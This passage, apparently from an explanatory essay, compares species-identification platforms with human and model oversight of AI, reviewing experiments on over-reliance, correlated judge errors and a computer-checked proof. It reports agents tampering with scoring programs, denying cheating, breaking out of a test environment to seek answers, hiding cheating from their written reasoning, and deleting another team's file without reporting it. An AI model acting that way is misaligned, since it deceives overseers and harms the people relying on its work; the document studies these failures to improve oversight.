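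The researchers could have a specialist check every picture that the classifier labels as the rare cat. In this survey, the classifier would mislabel about 100 of the 20,000 pictures of the common cat as the rare one, and checking them would take perhaps an afternoon. Without a specialist, the researchers could count the rare cat as present only after two sightings at a site. This would reduce the number of sites where it is wrongly recorded from 57 to about 24, but it would also remove any site where a real rare cat had walked past the camera only once.

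## Do the same biases appear when people check a language model's answers?

People who check a language model's answer also shift their own answers towards it, even when it is wrong. Researchers have measured this by asking people questions about law, medicine, facts and the conduct of AI systems, and showing them a model's answers. The most useful measure is how often people are right on the questions the model gets wrong, because a reviewer can improve on the model only on those questions.

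### Talking to a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer hard questions with a chatbot's help. Each person got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. The researchers had tested the chatbot on the questions beforehand and chose them so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

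Participants first gave a probability for each answer without help. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked and gave a new probability. The instructions suggested ways to catch the model's mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and rephrasing the question.

Accuracy rose from 55%, little better than guessing, to 71%. But anyone who had simply accepted the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

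The model's original answer was right in 576 cases and wrong in 192. People got 72 of those 192 right, but their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have got about 100 of the other 576 wrong. That net loss of about 30 answers accounts for the four-point drop.

On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so they were not simply following the model. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong. These participants told right answers from wrong ones better than the beginners in the bird experiment, who accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often after describing the bird.

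Moving towards the model's answers was also partly sensible. A person who knows nothing about evidence law should be about 75% sure of an answer from a source that is right three times in four. The researchers estimated that a typical participant ended up 81% sure. That is only slightly too high, but participants were still far too sure of the wrong answers because they could not tell which answers were wrong.

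Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people chose the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model had changed its answer and supported the right one. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. The rest were mostly accidental clicks and lucky guesses. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs, or on one that was deceiving people competently.

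An identifier on iNaturalist can compare a suggested name with the photograph. These participants could compare the model's claims only with its other claims, because they were not allowed to look anything up. The result matches what happens to beginners on identification platforms, but the participants faced harder conditions.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then let people look things up. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and gave another. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on three-quarters of the questions.

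Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, people became surer of it after doing research, so the research did not work as a check. This was true even of the later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for every question they got right.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain many true statements. It might give the right deadline and the right exception but apply the exception to the wrong party. A reader who looks up the deadline and finds it correct may then trust the whole answer more.

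Another possibility is that the questions were so difficult that even an honest search led people to the wrong answer. To rule this out, we would need to compare their answers on the questions GPT-4 got wrong with those of people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited a group who worked without AI, but it had only ten people, and they were not randomly assigned to it.

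Those ten averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Most of the 106 finished within a few points of 75%, which they would have got by accepting every answer. Seeing the model's answer may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the best.

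The identification platforms have not measured this. iNaturalist does not record how confident people are before and after they open a field guide. But the result is relevant to its accuracy audits, because a validator who sees the existing name and then looks it up may become more confident in it even if it is wrong.

Half of the freelancers also got a list of things to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, against 74% for those without it, and among the earlier recruits the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Specialists who read the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction.

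Both models were old by the time the study appeared. The chatbot in the first experiment was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the GPT-4 version dated from June 2023. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Knowing things the model doesn't know

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of sandwiching, with existing answer keys in place of experts. Some participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from specialised exams. Others answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. All of them could talk to an unreliable chatbot. With its help, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the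 chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The experiment was small, with five participants per task. The researchers excluded one from each group for scoring too high unaided, at 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. Sandwiching requires reviewers who know less than the model, so the exclusions made sense, but they also show how much the results of such a test depend on who the reviewers are.

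Recchia and colleagues examined the records of these conversations and found that people exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot on exam questions they ended up getting right than on those they got wrong, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was wider, 3.6 against 5.8. We might expect the opposite if cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes.

They suggest that people may have used a much simpler strategy, which was to answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answer to the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right with probability *a* on any question. Together they score

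k + (1 − k) × a

which is better than the model alone by k × (1 − a). If the person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 65% of the time, they score 79% together, 14 points more than the model. Nobody has to detect a single mistake. But if the model improves to 95%, the advantage shrinks to two points, and if it learns everything the person knows, the advantage disappears.

The evidence for this is indirect. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the talking helped. On the stories, where people also beat the model, conversation length made no difference. The simple strategy may explain the exam results but not the other results.

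It does match iNaturalist's safeguard, a second identifier whose knowledge comes from outside the model. That advantage should last longer on iNaturalist than in an exam, because the model hasn't yet learned most of the site's species.

The same pattern appears across many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

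The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One research team found both patterns in two tasks that used the same interface and the same kind of participants. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

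Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The experiments described here fit that hypothesis. The bumblebee visitors were slightly more accurate than the model and gained from its suggestions, while the people who questioned GPT-3.5 knew much less than it did and ended up doing worse than it. The hypothesis also suggests that a beginner who reviews a strong model's identifications may make them less accurate, while a specialist would improve them.

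Most of those experiments used AI from before the current chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, which they used AI agents to find and read. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first.

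Experiments in which people and the AI did different parts of a task had better results than those in which both did the whole task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that dividing the work, as Galaxy Zoo does, is better than having a person check every answer.

### Arguments for both answers

If people favour whatever supports the first answer they see, showing them the case for the other answer might help. Recchia and colleagues tested this in the experiment with 192 people. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by a model, one for each possible answer.

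Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the tests the researchers had planned in advance found no benefit. People who had read both arguments did move less towards the model's answer. Their odds on it rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5 for the others.

They were also right more often on the questions the model got wrong, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Designers of oversight would most like to see this result, but the researchers looked for it only after they had the data, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

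People who doubted the model more gave worse probabilities on average, because the model was right three times in four, though their accuracy was no lower.

Google DeepMind tested a similar remedy with less success. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, were accurate. An AI fact-checker helped them by searching the web, quoting what it found, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. One group saw two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts.

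These people did no better than people without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them ignored the material. It was twice as long as anything the other groups had to read, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides.

On identification platforms this remedy is untested, though the bumblebee website's tips for telling the suggested species apart came close.

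### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also ran ten versions of the task with separate groups of about 72 people each, varying whether the groups saw the search results, the quotations, the reasoning, the verdict and the AI's confidence. The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
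|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% figure follows from the group's overall accuracy of about 70%. People shown the full fact-check followed it whether it was right or wrong, and the benefit and harm nearly cancelled out. Only the version with just search results and quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

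People who saw only a verdict did slightly worse on the sentences where it was wrong, but that difference could have been chance. People did clearly worse when the verdict came with supporting reasoning or a confidence score. The quotations probably worked because the fact-checker had often found useful pages but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, so a reader who saw only the pages could draw the right one.

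Pl@ntNet's comparison pictures are evidence of this kind, but they appear with a ranked list of names. The DeepMind result suggests a version that nobody seems to have tried, in which the observer sees pictures and maps of several similar species but not which one the model ranks highest.

Offering people money for accuracy did not stop over-reliance. Jain and colleagues repeated the full fact-check and quotations-only versions, and offered to double people's pay if they got at least 80% right. Those who saw the full fact-check still did much worse where it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy also made no difference in the emissions experiment.

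Many of the same people returned for a later round, and with practice their unaided accuracy on the whole set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores now lowered their accuracy overall. A display that helps a platform's newcomers may therefore hinder the people who make most of its identifications.

### Newer models and longer lists

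Two experiments from 2026 tested lists of answers, which is how most identification apps present their suggestions.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Nearly all of the reliable gain came on questions the model had got right, where they improved by 17 points. On questions it had got wrong, they improved by five points, which could be chance.

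When the researchers read the responses, they noticed that people anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Pl@ntNet also puts its most probable species first, so its users could do the same.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, took precautions against these biases. They showed people three answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. In another version, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and left the rest to the person. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about safety, such as whether a chatbot was lying or a robot's plan was dangerous. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

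| Kind of help | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Anthropic's Sonnet | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions from Google's Gemini | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Each cell gives people's accuracy without help and then with it. The figures for "model right" can be calculated from the others. With help, people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the last column would have missed the problem.

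Shuffling the answers did not make people consider them equally. When the model's favoured answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right one on a test about lying, and 16% on a test about which reply a person would prefer. They could not see which answer the model favoured, so perhaps its explanation for that answer was more convincing. In the version with smaller questions, the model filled in 96% of the answers itself on a set of questions about cultures around the world, and people mostly reviewed its work, although the point had been to draw on their knowledge.

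The help also made people worse at catching unsafe plans, which is what oversight is for. Without help, people recognised 90% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81% when they had the three answers and 85% when they had the smaller questions.

These results contradict the bumblebee study, where wrong suggestions did no measurable harm, perhaps because visitors there had a key and got feedback.

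But the size of the drop is uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran the versions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. They also judged when the model was wrong from answers it had given on its own, which were not always the answers people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when tested but not when helping people. On one of those sets, the three answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, and some of that drop must come from worse advice.

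### Letting confidence decide who answers

The DeepMind team also tried keeping people and the AI apart. They ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave that verdict. If the share was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of people who had worked separately.

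| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with quotations | 91.3% |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, they scored 71% and the AI scored 61%. That was enough to raise the combined result. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used for scoring, which slightly inflates the result. Some of the people in the last row had also taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the final two-point gain.

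This matches the experience of Galaxy Zoo and has the same weakness. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and around 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. It made the other 125 or so confidently, and nobody reviewed them.

The later experiments found much smaller gains. Xu and colleagues improved on GPT-5-mini by only 0.4 percentage points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, too little for their study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on just 9% of the questions. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions, and it didn't help at all on the ones about deception.

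In that experiment people trailed the model by 19 points, so they had little to add. In a study by Shi and colleagues, the two were more evenly matched. Participants scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%, and they were often right on different questions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%, but no method reliably identified which to believe. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, model and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone.

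The problem was that the confidence scores only partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Across pairs of questions where a model got one right and one wrong, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right answer about 73% of the time and Gemini about 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling the scores to better match the models' accuracy did not necessarily help, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still give its right and wrong answers similar scores. The confidence of DeepMind's fact-checker was more useful, possibly because it did a single kind of task and had up to 50 attempts at each sentence.

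Shi and colleagues also compared people with a second model as a source of corrections. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their mistakes was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's mistakes and people's. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have given 75% accuracy, while choosing the better of either model's and people's answers would have given 78% or 79%. The museum visitors who sorted camera-trap pictures were useful for the same reason.

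## Where does the comparison with AI oversight break down?

People who check species names work under easier conditions than many people who check AI. Someone can usually find the right answer, training does not reward the classifier for winning approval, reviewers make different mistakes, each judgement takes seconds, and people can correct a wrong name years later. The experiments on language models also kept most of these conditions, because researchers need short questions with known answers to score hundreds of people. Much of the work developers now give to AI lacks several of these conditions.

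### Somebody can know the answer

A bee specialist who doubts a photograph can ask for the specimen, put it under a microscope or have its DNA sequenced. Few iNaturalist records are checked this way, but the site can get more reliable identifications for a sample of records, as it tries to do in its audits.

Nobody can check reviewers' answers against an expert's when the work is beyond any expert. Suppose a model designs a chip that no engineer can follow. The company can count how often its reviewers approve such designs and how often they agree with one another, but not how often they are right. Sandwiching cannot measure this either, because it needs experts to score the result. Anyone who applies a method tested by sandwiching to harder questions has to assume that it still works on them.

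Mathematics has a way around this problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

Nobody had to, because the proof is in Lean. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a proof assistant, introduced in 2013, that reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. A computer checks each step. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

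1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they cannot accept a false one.

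In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged his own checks of all 175,187 modules. One independent checking program checked the whole export in under 28 minutes. He ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof. That matters little here, because the results came from ordinary programs that anyone can run again.

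None of this required anybody to understand the proof, and KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody understood it yet. People only had to understand the statement, which is short. The statement was already in Mathlib before the proof, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people cannot oversee work they don't understand, but it covers only work with an exact definition of success. Some software has one, though even that definition can leave something out. If it requires only that a sorting program return its items in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. No one has an exact definition of good medical advice or a fair summary of a trial.

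The comparison is easier to defend when the answer often arrives later, as it does when a company builds a chip and sees whether it works. Waiting for the result is a poor way to find out whether a model should have had access to a hospital's drug supply, because patients could be harmed first.

### The classifier has no stake in approval

A species classifier learns to match pictures with names. Nobody adjusts it each time a user presses "Agree", although accepted suggestions can later become training labels. It cannot write a persuasive explanation, alter the record or behave differently during an audit. Its mistakes in a random sample of 1,000 records are therefore a fair guide to its mistakes elsewhere.

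Developers often train language models on reviewers' approval or on an automatic score. This reinforces whatever gets approved, including mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and reviewers approve every right answer and half of the wrong ones. They approve 95% of answers, and about 5% of those are wrong. After more training, the model is still right 90% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to see and reviewers catch only one in ten. They now approve 99% of answers, and about 9% of those are wrong. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

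Tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, show that some do exploit weak checks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

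These rates do not measure how often a model deceives a human reviewer, and they include only the cheating that a test's designers recognise. Asking a model whether it cheated may not help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit to cheating when asked. Cheating can also extend beyond the test. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

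Training can make it harder to catch cheating by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the written reasoning also affected the model's reward. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the amount of cheating rose by the same 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

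iNaturalist could expect something similar if it took points from observers who wrote "I just used the computer's suggestion". Fewer would write it, and identifiers would lose a useful warning.

The platforms have some experience of gaming by their users, who have something to gain from it, unlike the classifier. Some iNaturalist users may press "Agree" just to climb the leaderboards. But such careless clicking is easy to spot, and other users complain about it. AI training tries enormous numbers of answers and reinforces the ones that pass a check, so it is much better at finding gaps in the check than a few users are.

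Heavy cheating does seem avoidable, at least in testable forms, given Gray Swan's range of 0.8% to 62.8%. Developers can also partly restore the missing condition by keeping some checks out of training, as Google did with the reasoning in its comparison run. The platforms' audits would be a better model for those checks than for ones the AI has trained against.

### Reviewers make different mistakes

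Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes, as can happen when users copy a suggestion and the copy counts as a vote. On most platforms, users are already somewhat independent of each other because they learned from different books, teachers and places.

When there is too much AI output for people to check, developers use other language models as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the judges' mistakes overlap with those of the models they judge. Counting how often the models agree was not enough, since accurate models agree often anyway.

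Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. The expected agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies, whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected by chance, and higher scores mean that they share more mistakes. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, but CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

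For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would choose the same option on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from a larger Llama model from Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored with an answer key, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges still gave higher marks to similar models after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

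Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models, each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They do not know why, though harder questions explained little of the trend. They also found that when a weaker model labelled training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

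*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in two other collections of results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public source links the two.

Research from 2026 has turned this into a question of how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. For n judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is

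independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

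Skill estimates, which help so much on bird records, did little in Kohli's tests. Kohli tried both Dawid and Skene's tables of each judge's errors and votes weighted by accuracy, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. If every judge gives the same wrong answer, changing the weights cannot produce the right one.

People shared fewer mistakes than the models did on the same questions. Kohli's figure for independence was 4.0 to 5.8 votes for people, depending on the dataset, and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer key is the human majority, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

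Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Each judge had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of mistakes | Independent votes | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
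| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from rival companies, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from several companies therefore adds less protection than it seems to. A leading model and a small one shared far fewer mistakes, with a correlation of 0.07.

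Adding the small models doubled the number of independent votes in the panel of six, but the three leading models still had the most accurate majority vote. On another 300 pairs, about safety, both panels were less accurate, and the mixed panel did better, at 71% against 68% for the three. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of independent votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It is more useful for deciding how much to trust agreement among judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, counting every judge's vote separately produced a statistically significant difference, but a test that allowed for the overlap between judges did not.

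The pattern also appears outside general benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Changing the type of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a different kind of automated judge, and found that language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

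One defense of the comparison is that the platforms never had fully independent judges either, and that shared mistakes can at least be measured. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. A developer could then look for judges that make different mistakes. People are an obvious choice, since the experiments on people and language models found less overlap between human and machine mistakes than between the mistakes of two leading models. This defense depends on having trusted examples, and none exist for work beyond any expert, where agreement between judges is easiest to mistake for evidence.

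### Tasks are short, alike and numerous

Galaxy Zoo and Pl@ntNet can estimate how much to trust a volunteer because each person may judge hundreds of similar pictures. If a volunteer is right 80% of the time, a project needs to check about 246 of their answers against known ones to measure that accuracy to within five percentage points. At half a minute per answer, that is about two hours of the volunteer's work.

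If the person instead reviews software that an agent wrote, and each review takes a day, the same 246 answers would take about a year of working days. By then the developer would probably have replaced the agent. The reviews would also differ more from one another than 246 pictures of bees do. Someone good at finding mistakes in a payment system may be poor at finding them in a medical database.

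An obvious reply is to split a long task into short parts, have people check each part and estimate their skill from those checks. The Riemann proof is the best example of this working. Its 175,187 modules are all small enough for a program to check, and Lean's rules guarantee that the theorem follows if every step is valid, so nobody has to judge separately whether the parts together prove the theorem.

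Most long tasks come with no such guarantee. In one of Gray Swan's tests, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If each reviewer had seen only one step, then listing the files, picking a large one and deleting it would each have looked reasonable for someone who needed space. The agent's mistake was failing to find out who needed the file, so reviewers who saw only the steps it took would have had nothing to reject.

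Galaxy Zoo has had the same problem on a small scale. Its short questions about discs, bars and spiral arms make the answers easy to combine, but the questions cover only what astronomers thought to ask about. Volunteers could notice other things because they saw the whole image.

Small errors also accumulate. If a task has 100 parts and a reviewer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance of judging them all correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Unlike a checking program that practically never errs, people cannot go through 175,187 modules without this problem.

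Who splits the task also matters. When Google's Gemini split questions into smaller ones, people became worse at catching its mistakes. A model that divides its own work can leave the doubtful part in a piece that no one checks, even if nothing in its training encouraged this. Splitting is therefore most convincing when people define the parts in advance, as Galaxy Zoo's astronomers did, and someone also reviews the whole finished job.

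The reply is convincing for work that already comes in separate pieces. A reviewer can check 200 citations in a report one by one, and the results would soon show how reliable the reviewer is at this task. But those results would be little help in judging whether the report's argument is sound.

### A wrong record can wait for correction

A misidentified iNaturalist record does limited harm before someone corrects it, and the correction can still reach the next model's training data. This lets a platform publish identifications and correct them later, which would be reckless if mistakes were permanent.

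An agent may act within seconds of getting approval. If the approval was wrong, correcting the record does not bring back a deleted file or recall a sent message. Learning a year later that the reviewer was unreliable also does little good.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of the range of harm, using 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents collected from public posts. The agent did something destructive in 17.2% of the reports, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. People are also more likely to post about a disaster than a minor nuisance, and cannot post about harm they never noticed, so the figures do not measure how often agents cause damage. The figures also do not show how many of these actions a person had approved.

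In 79% of the reports in the same collection, however, there was no real damage or the user could recover what they had lost. Much of what agents do is reversible, and companies can make more of it reversible by keeping backups, letting an agent work on a copy, or holding a payment for a day before it goes out. Each of these measures gives a second reviewer time to disagree, as iNaturalist does.

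But delay costs money, and companies use agents partly to save time. Some acts, such as publishing a person's private details, also can't be undone, so a reviewer's first decision has to be right. iNaturalist lets two people confirm a record and waits for a specialist to find the mistakes, which offers little guidance for such acts.

Mistakes on the platforms can be harmful or hard to undo. A researcher may download a wrong record and publish a map based on it before anyone corrects the record, though the researcher can still publish a new map.

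### Which kinds of AI review come closest

The table compares five kinds of review. It leaves out whether reviewers make different mistakes, because that depends mainly on who does the reviewing.

| Kind of review | Can someone know the answer? | Is the AI free of a stake in approval? | Are tasks short and alike? | Can people undo mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data for training | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes, by relabelling and retraining |
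| Checking single facts | Usually | Not if it learned from people's ratings | Yes | Until someone relies on the claim |
| Content review | Mostly, if the rules are clear | Usually, but the people posting have one | Yes | Mostly |
| Long agent tasks | Sometimes | Often not | No | Sometimes |
| Research beyond any expert | Not at the time | Often not | No | Depends on its use |

Labelling is the closest match because the platforms do it themselves. A company that has a model propose labels for X-rays and asks radiologists to confirm them can use nearly all the lessons from iNaturalist and Galaxy Zoo about aggregation rules, retirement and audits.

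Fact-checking is the next best match if the claims are short and sources exist. A good match lets researchers find out when reviewers are unreliable, though it does not make them reliable. Google DeepMind's team knew which claims were true, so it could detect that people were following wrong fact-checks and try another display.

In content review, a model flags posts that may break a site's rules and a moderator decides. The tasks are short and plentiful, and the site can restore a post that it removed by mistake. However, a moderator who approves a threat may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The main difference from identifying birds is that some people write their posts to get past the model.

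Long agent tasks and research beyond any expert's ability have little in common with the work done on identification platforms. Computer-checked proofs also meet few of the conditions that make the platforms work, but they are more trustworthy than any crowd's judgment because a program checks them. Other advanced work would need a comparable substitute for the crowd, or a reviewer who can see the whole job before anything irreversible happens.

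Many real systems combine easy and hard cases. A customer-service agent might sort messages by topic and issue refunds. The company could supervise the sorting much as Galaxy Zoo supervises its galaxy classifications, by checking random samples and sending people the messages the agent is unsure how to sort. It would need stricter controls on the refunds, especially if customers learn which stories get the agent to pay.
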